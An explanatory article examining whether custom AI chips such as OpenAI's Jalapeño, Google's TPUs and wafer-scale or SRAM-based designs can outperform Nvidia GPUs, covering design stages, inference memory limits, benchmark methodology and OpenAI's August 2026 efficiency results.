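# Can AI Labs Build Chips That Beat GPUs? Performance, People and Cost

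## What does it mean for a custom chip to beat a GPU?

Custom AI chips are processors that a company designs, or pays others to help design, for its own data centres. They compete with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip on which most AI runs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at once, and later made them programmable so that researchers could use them for other work. Neural networks suit this parallel hardware very well. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI chip mainly multiplies matrices (grids of numbers), and that every matrix multiplication consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. A chip runs AI well if it can do a huge number of these steps at once and get the numbers to them in time.

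An accelerator is any chip built to speed up AI, including a GPU. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which anyone can buy, so their designers have to serve thousands of customers whose programs they have never seen. A custom chip has one main user. The best-known examples are Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Custom chips are often called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). The distinction isn't strict, since Google also rents TPUs to outsiders.

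### From an idea to a running rack

Jalapeño's development is easy to follow because many of its dates are public. OpenAI started hiring for the chip in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The first stage is architecture, which means deciding how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory of which kind, and how the parts exchange data. The customer does this because its main contribution is knowledge of its own models. Its engineers test ideas on a simulator, a program that predicts how fast a chip would run before it is built. OpenAI's predictions are within 5% of the real hardware. The next stage is logic design, in which engineers turn the architecture into code that specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. The customer and its design partner often share this stage.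 The customer tends to write the chip's distinctive parts, and the partner supplies standard blocks, such as the circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips.

While the design is being coded, engineers at both the lab and its design partner verify it with an enormous number of simulated tests, because a mistake that may take an afternoon to fix in code takes months to fix in silicon. Physical design turns the code into a layout, placing billions of transistors and the wires between them so that signals arrive on time and no spot overheats. This step is usually the speciality of the design partner, which for OpenAI is Broadcom.

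Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the foundry. Jalapeño reached it in November 2025, about 16 months after the first hires, a pace Shan and colleagues call extremely fast. The foundry (TSMC of Taiwan) then makes masks, the stencils used to print circuits with light, and takes silicon wafers through hundreds of processing steps. By late August 2026 OpenAI's engineers had had chips for only three months, so the first ones must have come back roughly half a year after tape-out. During this first period, called bring-up, the customer and its partner power up the chip, look for faults and get software running. They then send the foundry a corrected version. Jalapeño's first version, or stepping, is A0. The second, B0, was already in the foundry in August and improves performance per watt by about 25%.

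A processor die needs memory beside it to run large models. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that a packaging line, often the foundry's own, mounts next to the processor in a single package. Nobody can test the chip properly until this is done, so OpenAI's November tape-out covered the package as well as the die. A system builder, typically a contract manufacturer of servers, assembles the packages into trays and racks with ordinary processors, network cables and cooling. The customer, or a cloud company that rents to it, provides the building and the electricity. In August 2026 Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Production was due to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. A fast programme therefore takes about three and a half years from first hires to a large fleet.

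Merchant chips go through the same stages. Nvidia designs its own chips, and TSMC makes them. Jalapeño's main die is about the same size as one of Nvidia's Rubin dies and is made with the same process. A custom chip therefore starts with no manufacturing advantage, so any advantage has to come from its design or price.

### Training, inference and the cost of speed

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and needs thousands of chips working together. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can go. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token it has to fetch weights from memory again, along with a growing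 record of the conversation, so memory speed becomes the limit.

Serving many people at once is cheaper per person because they can share that memory traffic. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* use the example of GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With one user, the chips must read about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second, which would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for that user. Real servers are far slower, because GPUs also lose time starting and synchronising many separate kernels, the low-level routines that each carry out one operation. Fetching the weights and starting the kernels take about as long for a hundred users as for one, so operators batch requests, and the chip fetches the weights once for everybody in the batch.

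Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave a hypothetical example in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. The same hardware can serve 100 users at 10 tokens per second each, for a total of 1,000, or one user at 250. The single user gets answers 25 times faster, but each token costs four times as much because the hardware produces a quarter as many.

A toy model comes close to those figures. In it, each decode step gives every user one token and takes 3 milliseconds plus 1 millisecond per user.

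| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ms | 250 | 250 |
| 7 | 10 ms | 100 | 700 |
| 17 | 20 ms | 50 | 850 |
| 97 | 100 ms | 10 | 970 |

The third column is interactivity and the fourth is throughput. Most services would like to be in the middle rows, where going from 97 users to 17 makes each of them five times faster and reduces total throughput by only an eighth. Real machines lose more throughput at the fast end. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut throughput per GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200. A chip's performance is therefore a curve of throughput against interactivity, and two chips' curves can cross, so which chip is better can depend on the interactivity a service needs.

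### Which yardstick?

Tokens per second per chip is the simplest measure, but a poor one, because chips differ so much in size, power and price. In November 2026, Nvidia reported results for two of its systems running Kimi K3, a large open model, at 50 tokens per second per user or a little more (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). A system from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, produced 41,414 tokens per second with 32 chips and 101 kilowatts. A GB300 system, from the previous Blackwell generation, produced 2,210 with 48 chips and 60 kilowatts. The Rubin system produced 28 times as many tokens per second per chip but 11 times as many per watt, because it draws two and a half times as much power per chip.

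A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per watt equals tokens per joule. The Rubin run produced about 0.41 tokens per joule and the GB300 run about 0.037. The Rubin result is provisional, and the GB300 system was handling only one request per chip, the least efficient end of its curve, so the gap could be much narrower at a slower speed. For training, Koparkar puts Rubin's gain at no more than twofold per GPU.

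Tokens per dollar is measured against total cost of ownership (TCO), which covers buying, powering, housing and operating the hardware over its life. A chip can win on this measure through better commercial terms as well as better engineering, and part of the appeal of a custom chip is that the buyer pays a design partner's profit margin instead of Nvidia's larger one. Interactivity works best as a condition on the other measures, such as tokens per joule or per dollar at 50 tokens per second per user.

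Which of these a company should care about depends on what it is short of. For example, a company with a 100-megawatt site might choose between two hypothetical chips. Chip X produces 2 tokens per joule, and filling the site with it costs $5 billion over its life. Chip Y produces 1.2 tokens per joule, and filling the site with it costs $2.5 billion. A company that cannot get more electricity but can sell the extra tokens picks X and pays the extra $2.5 billion, because the full site then produces 200 million tokens per second instead of 120 million. A company that has only $2.5 billion picks Y, because the same money spent on X would fill half the site and produce 100 million tokens per second.

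Shan and colleagues put OpenAI in the first group, which is limited by power rather than by money or floor space, and say this is why it designs for performance per watt. This constraint is common because arranging a grid connection takes longer than buying chips. In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also chose a power-based measure, agents served per megawatt, as the lead metric for its hardware test.

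### A fair comparison

The fair comparison for a custom chip is the GPU generation on sale when it arrives, since the lab would otherwise order that. A custom chip can look excellent on any of these measures next to an older GPU, and Nvidia releases new generations faster than a lab can design its first chip. Shan and colleagues apply this caveat to their own headline result, which puts Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, was already starting to reach customers in August 2026, long before Jalapeño will be available in quantity. They estimate that a Rubin rack delivers 5.4 times the tokens per megawatt of GB200, the first Blackwell rack, so a chip twice as good as GB200 on that measure would deliver well under half of what Rubin does.

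Software further complicates the comparison, because a chip keeps getting faster after launch as programmers improve its kernels. Nvidia's software work raised its scores by up to 1.6 times between the April and September 2026 rounds of one benchmark, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some speeds in less than two weeks. Shan and colleagues therefore compare early Jalapeño results with early Rubin results, and with GB200 results from 2025, when that system was equally new. This is sensible, but it assumes that Jalapeño's software will keep improving as Nvidia's has. That assumption is safer for a company with as many programmers as Nvidia than for a lab with its first chip.

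The comparison also has to use the same model and settings on both chips. Dylan Patel says TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly and other models very well, because the Chinese lab designed parts of its models to fit Nvidia's chips. The settings that matter a lot include the length of prompts and answers, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, and speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding alone cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, more than most claimed differences between chips.

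### The public benchmarks

Two public benchmarks provide most of the comparable numbers. One is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. It tests open models daily with the latest software, on more than $50 million of hardware that cloud companies, chipmakers and labs make available, and plots throughput, cost and power against interactivity. Most results so far are for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis expected to add Google's seventh-generation TPU soon, and Nvidia had committed to submitting Rubin results.

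The usual InferenceX test is a single exchange with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, which is unlike how coding agents use a model. To address this, SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX in August (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which replays real coding sessions with many turns and a median input of 140,000 tokens. A chip that does well on the short test may do worse on AgentX, because the system also has to store and find earlier parts of long conversations. SemiAnalysis calls InferenceX vendor-neutral and publishes its results and configurations, but it also sells research on the companies it tests and depends on them for hardware.

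MLPerf is older and more formal. MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 125 member organisations, writes the rules, and companies run the tests themselves and submit their results for peer review. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs trained models. A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, sends requests to the system over a network connection, as a customer would, and plots throughput against interactivity. MLCommons (2026) used a stepped line through the measured points because a smooth curve would suggest speeds that no one had reached.

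Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, which is a major weakness when using it to judge custom chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all took part in the April 2026 inference round, but their systems, models and scenarios differed so much that The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) rated the results only partly comparable. Google did not enter its current TPU, Ironwood, in that round (Kim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). It did enter Ironwood for training in November, when Google (2026) published ten results across TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. MLCommons listed 24 organisations for the June training round, including Google but not Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Tesla. The available numbers for most custom chips come from the companies that own them.

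## Where can a specialised design gain on a GPU, and where can it not?

Independent measurements of custom chips are scarce, but the engineering gives a fair idea of how large an advantage to expect. A chip has limited area and power, which its designers divide between doing arithmetic and moving numbers to where the arithmetic happens. A specialised chip gains mainly by using less area and power to move numbers.

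### The cost of fetching a number

An AI chip repeats a step called a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. In a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope built a circuit for this step from logic gates. It works like long multiplication on paper. For two 4-bit numbers, it multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 AND gates. It then adds up the columns and the running total using 16 full adders (small circuits that add three bits). A p-bit by q-bit multiplier needs p × q of each, so 8-bit numbers need 64, and halving the number of bits in both numbers cuts the area to about a quarter.

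The saving is a bit smaller in practice, because AI chips use floating-point numbers, and the circuitry that handles the exponent doesn't shrink as much. Up to the B200, Nvidia's chips ran twice as fast each time the number of bits halved. From the B300 on, 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 8-bit. Pope told the podcasters Sekar and Lyons, in *Reiner Pope (MatX)*, that number formats had been the best single source of chip performance in the past decade. This gives custom chips little advantage, though, since Nvidia's GPUs use 4-bit formats too.

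The bigger opportunity used to be in the circuits around the multiplier. A simple processor core keeps its numbers in registers, which are small storage cells next to the arithmetic circuits. Before each operation, the core has to select two numbers to multiply and a running total to add to. With eight registers of p bits, each selector needs 8p AND gates, so the three selectors need 24p, compared with 4p for the 4-bit multiplier they serve. Pope estimates that reading and writing registers takes up about seven-eighths of such a circuit. He says Nvidia's GPU cores worked essentially this way before the Volta generation of 2017.

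### What a systolic array saves, and when it wastes

A systolic array uses each number it fetches in many multiplications. It is a grid of multiply-accumulate cells, each holding one of the model's weights. Input numbers enter at the side and pass along the rows from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum to the cell below. Finished results come out at the bottom.

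A 128 × 128 array performs 16,384 multiply-accumulates per clock tick once it is full, while taking in 128 numbers and putting out 128. To do the same work, 16,384 simple cores would read 49,152 numbers from their registers. The chip must also load the weights into the array, but they stay there for many inputs, so it can load them slowly, one row at a time, over a few wires.

This is the idea behind Google's TPU, and it was a large advantage for a few years. Then Nvidia put small grids of the same kind, its Tensor Cores, into Volta and every later data-centre GPU. Pope now describes a GPU as a lot of tiny TPUs tiled across a chip. The two now differ mainly in the size of their grids. A TPU has a few large ones, which do more arithmetic per fetch and need less control circuitry. A GPU has many small ones, each beside its own vector units (the circuits that do everything except multiply matrices),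 so data can move between the two kinds of unit over many more wires.

Cells in a large array sit idle when a matrix does not fill the grid. To multiply by a 300 × 300 matrix, a 256 × 256 array needs four passes, three of them mostly empty, and uses only 34% of its cells on average. A 128 × 128 array uses 61%, and a 64 × 64 array uses 88%. The matrices in a large model have thousands of rows, so the waste is usually much smaller, but it grows when software splits the matrices across many chips.

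A chart from a Hot Chips talk by Google's Norrie and Patil (2020) shows this trade-off for different arrangements of the same number of cells. Four 128 × 128 arrays achieved 1.6 times the utilisation of a single 256 × 256 array, and sixteen 64 × 64 arrays achieved 1.7 times. Each halving of the array's side also halved the arithmetic done per number fetched. Google chose 128 × 128, which gave most of the utilisation gain of the 64 × 64 design with a third of the extra data movement.

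Google later returned to a 256 × 256 array for Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, which can do four times as many operations per tick as a result. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google researchers, gives the drawback: a model's matrices have to be twice as large in each dimension to keep the array full. Newer designs try to avoid this trade-off. MatX has announced an array that can split into smaller ones, and OpenAI's Jalapeño accepts small matrices. Shan and colleagues contrast Jalapeño with the very large arrays of TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the chips of the start-up Etched.

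### The memory limit on decode

Better arithmetic helps most in training and prefill. In decode, where the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, memory sets a hard limit:

speed per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 terabytes per second. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, one chip can read them 15,400 ÷ 70 = 220 times per second. At one token per read, a user gets at most 220 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Speculative decoding raises this limit by confirming several guessed tokens per read, but each read still takes as long.

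The number that matters is the bytes read, which can be much smaller than the size of the model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide part of each layer into many blocks (experts) and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer.

Users in a batch share the reading of the weights, but the chip has to read a separate KV cache, the record of the conversation so far, for each of them. Suppose each user's cache takes up 1 gigabyte. Jalapeño's package holds about 230 gigabytes, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026), which leaves room for about 160 users beside the weights. If memory is the only limit, the chip's ceilings are these:

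| Users at once | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 217 | 217 |
| 16 | 86 | 179 | 2,865 |
| 64 | 134 | 115 | 7,355 |
| 150 | 220 | 70 | 10,500 |

With 150 users, each gets a third of the speed and the chip produces 48 times as many tokens. This gain depends heavily on conversations being short. Coding agents work with prompts of 100,000 tokens or more, and if the cache grows to 10 gigabytes per user, only 16 users fit. Each then gets 67 tokens per second, and the chip's total output falls to about 1,070 tokens per second.

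Spreading the model over several chips raises the speed per user. With eight chips, each reads an eighth of the weights, and the ceiling becomes 1,760 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer. If those exchanges add half a millisecond per token, the ceiling drops to about 940, so eight chips answer a user only a little over four times as fast as one. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the Google engineers Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each message matters more here than link bandwidth, because the messages in decode are small and frequent.

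Real systems come near these limits. In an example from the Google textbook, a model with 200 billion two-byte parameters runs on 32 fourth-generation TPUs. Each chip has to read 12.5 gigabytes per token, which takes about 10 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 100 tokens per second. Small batches come close to that rate.

A specialised design has its clearest opportunity to gain on a GPU in memory. Ma and Patterson note that arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. They also wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, and that the inference versions were cut-down training chips. A designer who expects mostly decode can pair less arithmetic with more memory bandwidth, and can shorten the fixed delays that keep a GPU from reaching its maximum speed when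 it serves only a few users.

### Weights in SRAM

A more radical way around the limit is to drop HBM and keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, as Groq and Cerebras did. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and uses half its area for memory. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras* that the company's current chip, the WSE-3, reads its SRAM at 21 petabytes per second, more than a thousand times the bandwidth of Jalapeño's HBM.

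With this much bandwidth, the WSE-3 does not need large batches. In an example from the Google textbook, a fifth-generation TPU reading a weight matrix from HBM has to serve about 271 requests at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Reading from its small on-chip memory, the same TPU needs between 11 and 20. The WSE-3 can do about 15.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, less than one for each byte it can read, so a single request is enough to use its full arithmetic capacity. Cerebras can therefore offer thousands of tokens per second per user, which Xie and colleagues call impossible for chips that depend on HBM.

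The drawback is capacity. The WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, while a current Blackwell GPU holds 288 gigabytes in eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM3E, the previous generation of HBM. Groq's latest chip holds half a gigabyte, so the 70-gigabyte model above would need 140 of those chips. Without counting KV caches, a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 35 of the Blackwell GPUs or 228 Cerebras wafers. The GPUs would draw about 50 kilowatts in total and the wafers 5.7 megawatts.

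The wafers would also do far more arithmetic than the 35 GPUs, so the money isn't wasted if enough customers want very fast answers from that one model. But the operator has to buy the whole set before serving any customers. The links between wafers are another weakness, at 150 gigabytes per second for each WSE-3. SemiAnalysis reports that the next Cerebras system, the CS-4, doubles this bandwidth but keeps the same 44 gigabytes of SRAM.

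Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is insufficient, noting that both companies later had to add external memory. They are right about capacity but miss how much people have paid for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was initially 2.5 times as fast, and 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending went to that mode in April 2026. Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's technology, and TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a Groq chip without HBM became part of the Vera Rubin platform.

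MatX is trying to combine the two kinds of memory in one package, with the weights in SRAM and the KV caches in HBM, so that all of the HBM bandwidth goes to the caches. Pope adds that when each request finishes sooner, fewer requests are in progress, so each one can have a larger share of the HBM and a longer context. The argument is sound, but MatX is a start-up arguing for its own chip, and it has yet to manufacture in volume.

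### How large a gain to expect

Specialised designs and GPUs share several limits. Custom chips are made on the same foundry lines as Nvidia's, where the lithography machines cannot print a die larger than 858 square millimetres. Cerebras gets past this by leaving the wafer whole and wiring its 84 dies together. The same three companies sell HBM to everybody, and Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper.

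Heat is the other limit on both kinds of chip. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Sequoia Capital that data-centre and desktop chips have peaked at about one watt per square millimetre for at least two decades. At that density, a die of the maximum size can use roughly 860 watts. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and each Rubin compute die at 900 to 1,150. Engineers are working on ways to push more power into the silicon, but Patel expects the result to be less efficient in some cases. At the same power, a chip can produce more tokens only by using less energy on each one.

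A specialised design that removed a third of the energy a GPU uses per token would produce 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. Removing half would double the output, and a tenfold gain would require removing 90%. Roughly that much may have been avoidable when seven-eighths of a core's circuitry was used for registers, but this is much harder to believe of a GPU that already has Tensor Cores.

The specifications of Jalapeño and Rubin fit this pattern. Jalapeño peaks at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 700 watts, and a Rubin die peaks at 17.5 quadrillion on at least 900, so at Rubin's lower power setting the two do about the same arithmetic per watt. But Jalapeño has about twice Rubin's memory bandwidth per watt, based on published pin speeds and stack counts. A chip like this should have little or no advantage on prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, and an advantage of up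 to about two times on decode, perhaps more at high interactivity, where a GPU's fixed delays slow it most.

OpenAI reports 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt of Blackwell-generation systems at peak throughput, and 2.1 to 4.1 times the performance in highly interactive use. The Blackwell systems have older memory, so specialisation doesn't account for all of the gain.

### Huang's case for programmability

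Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks even this approach misses the point. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, he said that manufacturing progress now improves chips by about 25% a year, and that gains of ten or a hundred times can come only from changing the algorithm and how the computer runs it. Researchers keep inventing new forms of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), models that replace part of the attention with something else, and models that combine text-prediction and image-generation techniques. He argued that the best hardware is able to run anything, because nobody can know which of these will win.

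His main evidence is that Blackwell is 50 times better than Hopper, the generation before it, although its transistors are only about 75% better. The gain is real, but its size depends on how the model is served. Dylan Patel puts it at about 30 times for a well-optimised DeepSeek model, and Xie and colleagues show a Blackwell rack delivering 20 times an H100's throughput at 40 tokens per second per user and 100 times at 120. A good part of the gain comes from connecting 72 GPUs so closely that they can run one mixture-of-experts model together. A custom chip programme can do the same, and Google links thousands of TPUs in one network.

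Dwarkesh Patel objected that AI consists of very predictable matrix multiplications, so a chip built for them loses little. He also noted that arguably two of the three best models, Claude and Gemini, had been trained on TPUs. This seems to be the strongest evidence against Huang. If specialised hardware held back the invention of new algorithms, it should have held back Google and Anthropic, and it evidently has not. Huang replied that Anthropic was a single exceptional customer, won by investments that Nvidia could not match at the time. That may explain why Anthropic chose TPUs, but not why its models turned out so well on them.

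Pope replies that chip designers can ignore about 95% of the news about models, because an agent that writes code for an hour is still doing prefill and decode. He sees changes only in sizing. Sparser mixtures of experts need faster links between chips, and agents that wait hours for a program to finish need somewhere to store their KV caches. The history of the TPU partly supports him, since Google kept the 128 × 128 array from the third generation to the fifth, while language models changed enormously. Both men sell chips, so each has a commercial interest in his position.

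A large lab can also shape the model to suit the chip. OpenAI says it built Jalapeño around the kernels, memory movement and serving patterns that matter most to it. Dylan Patel considers this joint design the largest source of progress in AI. He says DeepSeek chose the dimensions of the experts in its V3 model for Hopper, and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chip, while Google tunes each Gemini generation to a particular TPU. He also says OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, and thinks that moving OpenAI to TPUs, or training Anthropic's and Google's models on GPUs, could be a terrible decision.

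The network between chips matters as well as the array. Nvidia's switches let any of 72 GPUs reach any other directly. A TPU can reach about 8,000 chips, but its messages pass through neighbouring chips on the way.

These examples show that a lab which controls both its model and its chip can get more out of each, but that the result is fragile. Patel says a new Gemini runs poorly on the previous TPU, and most open models run best on Nvidia because that is the hardware their makers had. He also says people at the labs don't know which model architecture they will be using in a year. Even a fast chip programme takes about three and a half years from the first hires to a large fleet, which must then run for several more years to recover its cost. A lab that designs a chip around its present model is therefore betting that the chip will suit models it hasn't invented yet. Patel compares this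 to getting stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than any near it but not the best overall.

OpenAI specialised Jalapeño for inference but kept the design general across inference workloads. The chip doesn't divide its hardware into fixed pools for prefill and decode, because the mix of work keeps changing, and it runs models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as OpenAI's own. One of those models uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels until it ran the benchmark, and OpenAI's coding models wrote them quickly. This weakens Huang's argument, because a custom chip took on an unfamiliar algorithm in a short time. But that algorithm still relied on matrix multiplication. An algorithm that relied on irregular, data-dependent steps would suit the TPU badly, for example, because a single control core directs thousands of arithmetic units together.

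Nvidia has also bet on specialisation by adding Groq's chip. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that he did so because some customers would now pay much more for faster tokens. He also said that his engineers had simulated rival architectures, including wafer-sized chips, and found them worse, and that he would put any extra money into Nvidia's own architecture.

Google is also hedging across chip designs. Dylan Patel says it is developing three separate TPU designs, one of them very different from the others, and renting GPUs from xAI at $11 an hour each. The shortage of computing capacity explains some of that price, but some of Google's projects outside its main Gemini work use mostly GPUs anyway.

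## Did OpenAI's first chip beat Nvidia's GPUs?

Jalapeño beat Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs per watt in the benchmarks OpenAI published in August 2026. Its lead was modest at full throughput and large when the systems had to answer quickly. It also beat Rubin's first results per watt, but the evidence for that is weaker. Nobody has published a test of Jalapeño on the long agent sessions that now dominate inference, and by early December 2026 OpenAI had not announced that any of the chips were serving customers.

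### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance ASIC. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to the same tape-out, in November 2025.

SemiAnalysis counts from the first hires in mid-2024, while OpenAI's nine months from initial design to tape-out start in February 2025. OpenAI probably spent most of the time in between recruiting engineers and deciding what to build. It has not explained what it means by "initial design," and Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024, so some architecture work probably falls outside the nine months.

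Broadcom's involvement goes back further, to about April 2024 or earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working together for more than 18 months when they agreed in October 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips.

The 16-month figure is the better guide for a company planning its first chip, because that company would also have to hire a team. Nine months is closer to what an existing team might need for its next chip. OpenAI's announcement describes the nine months as running from design to production, but that overstates its progress, since in June 2026 it had only engineering samples running one of its coding models in a lab.

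### One large die and fast memory

OpenAI designed the core of the chip. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the network chips, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Each package has one compute die about as large as can be printed, a small separate die for connections to other chips, and HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 gigabytes of memory. TrendForce's figure of about 230 is probably the same amount in decimal units.

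The natural comparison is with the GB300, the later and faster version of Blackwell. Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about nine-tenths of the GB300 package's 15 quadrillion. It reads its memory at 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice the GB300's 8, and its power rating is 700 watts, half the GB300's 1,400.

The chip is much slower on 8-bit numbers, at 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. OpenAI is therefore relying on its models working well in 4 bits. Tom's Hardware doubts that the 4-bit format is precise enough for training, though OpenAI did not design the chip for training.

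The design is unusual in how its cores reach the memory. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory, so each request passes through a complicated shared system, which is slow. The GPU does a lot of other work while it waits. That works well with a large batch of users but badly with a few, because there isn't enough other work to fill the wait.

Jalapeño divides its cores and memory into 64 slices. Each slice of cores has a short, direct path to its own memory of about 3.4 gigabytes, which it can read at about 240 gigabytes per second. Programmers place the weights and KV caches in advance so that each slice mostly uses its own data. When the slices have to combine results, for example after each has multiplied its share of a matrix, they use a separate network built for that purpose. Shan and colleagues think the simpler memory system and on-chip network save a great deal of power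 compared with Nvidia's and Google's designs.

Each core also has a small cache and can execute instructions out of order, so it can work on whichever data has arrived. Other AI accelerators mostly rely on software to move data into place before a core needs it. OpenAI's approach shortens the pauses between steps, but it depends on prefetching, in which the hardware requests data ahead of time. If the data comes late, the core sits idle. TechInsights notes that this approach is harder to predict than software-controlled movement, and that OpenAI uses its coding model, Codex, to search for a good prefetch pattern for each kernel.

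Each rack holds 128 chips in 16 trays of eight, and stands next to a host rack of ordinary processors that manage them. The chip rack draws 130 kilowatts and the host rack draws about 31 in production, for a total of roughly 160, although OpenAI provisions 50 for the host rack. Within a rack, every chip can exchange data with the others at 600 gigabytes per second. A second network connects 16 racks into a system of 2,048 chips, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip.

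That is far more than today's models need. A model with 20 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 10 terabytes, and a single rack has about 27 terabytes of HBM. Shan and colleagues say the network between the chips makes up only about 10% of the system's cost, and they see its extra reach as a cheap way to prepare for much larger models and longer contexts.

### What OpenAI measured

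OpenAI ran the usual InferenceX test, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, on three open models: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and the one-trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2.5. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS and with the GB300 on the other two, without speculative decoding on any system. OpenAI divided each system's throughput, which appears to count prompt and answer tokens together, by the rated power of its accelerator packages: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300.

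These are the results in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair:

| Model | Peak tokens per second per kW | Fastest tokens per second per user | Shortest time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1,459 and 535 (2.7 times) | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
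| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7 times) | 700 and 169 (4.1 times) | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5 times) | 694 and 182 (3.8 times) | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

The peak results are about what you would expect from the specifications. At full throughput, with eight prompt tokens for every answer token, much of the chips' work is prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed. Jalapeño has 1.8 times the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic per watt, and it produced 1.5 to 1.7 times the tokens.

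The speed results are better than expected from the specifications. A single user's speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Jalapeño has 1.9 times as much per package but answered about four times as fast. The remaining factor of two may come from shorter delays in its memory system or from spreading the model over more chips, since OpenAI does not give the number of chips used for each result.

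OpenAI's largest claims compare throughput per kilowatt at the highest speed the GPU can reach. On DeepSeek R1, that speed is 169 tokens per second per user. Jalapeño then produces 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 produces 118, a ratio of 104. The ratios for the other two models are 54 and 56. They are so high because the GPU serves very few users at its top speed and produces only 1% of its peak output, while Jalapeño still produces 62% of its own peak at that speed.

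Turning off speculative decoding also understates the GPU's top speed. SemiAnalysis's July results for a GB300 rack, which appear to include speculative decoding, reach 300 tokens per second per user on the same model. An operator selling fast answers on GPUs would certainly use speculative decoding. A more realistic comparison is Shan and colleagues' result for Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second per user, where Jalapeño did more than nine times as well as the next best chip. Jalapeño also leads Blackwell per megawatt at almost every speed in their main chart, even though the rival chips can use speculative decoding there and Jalapeño doesn't.

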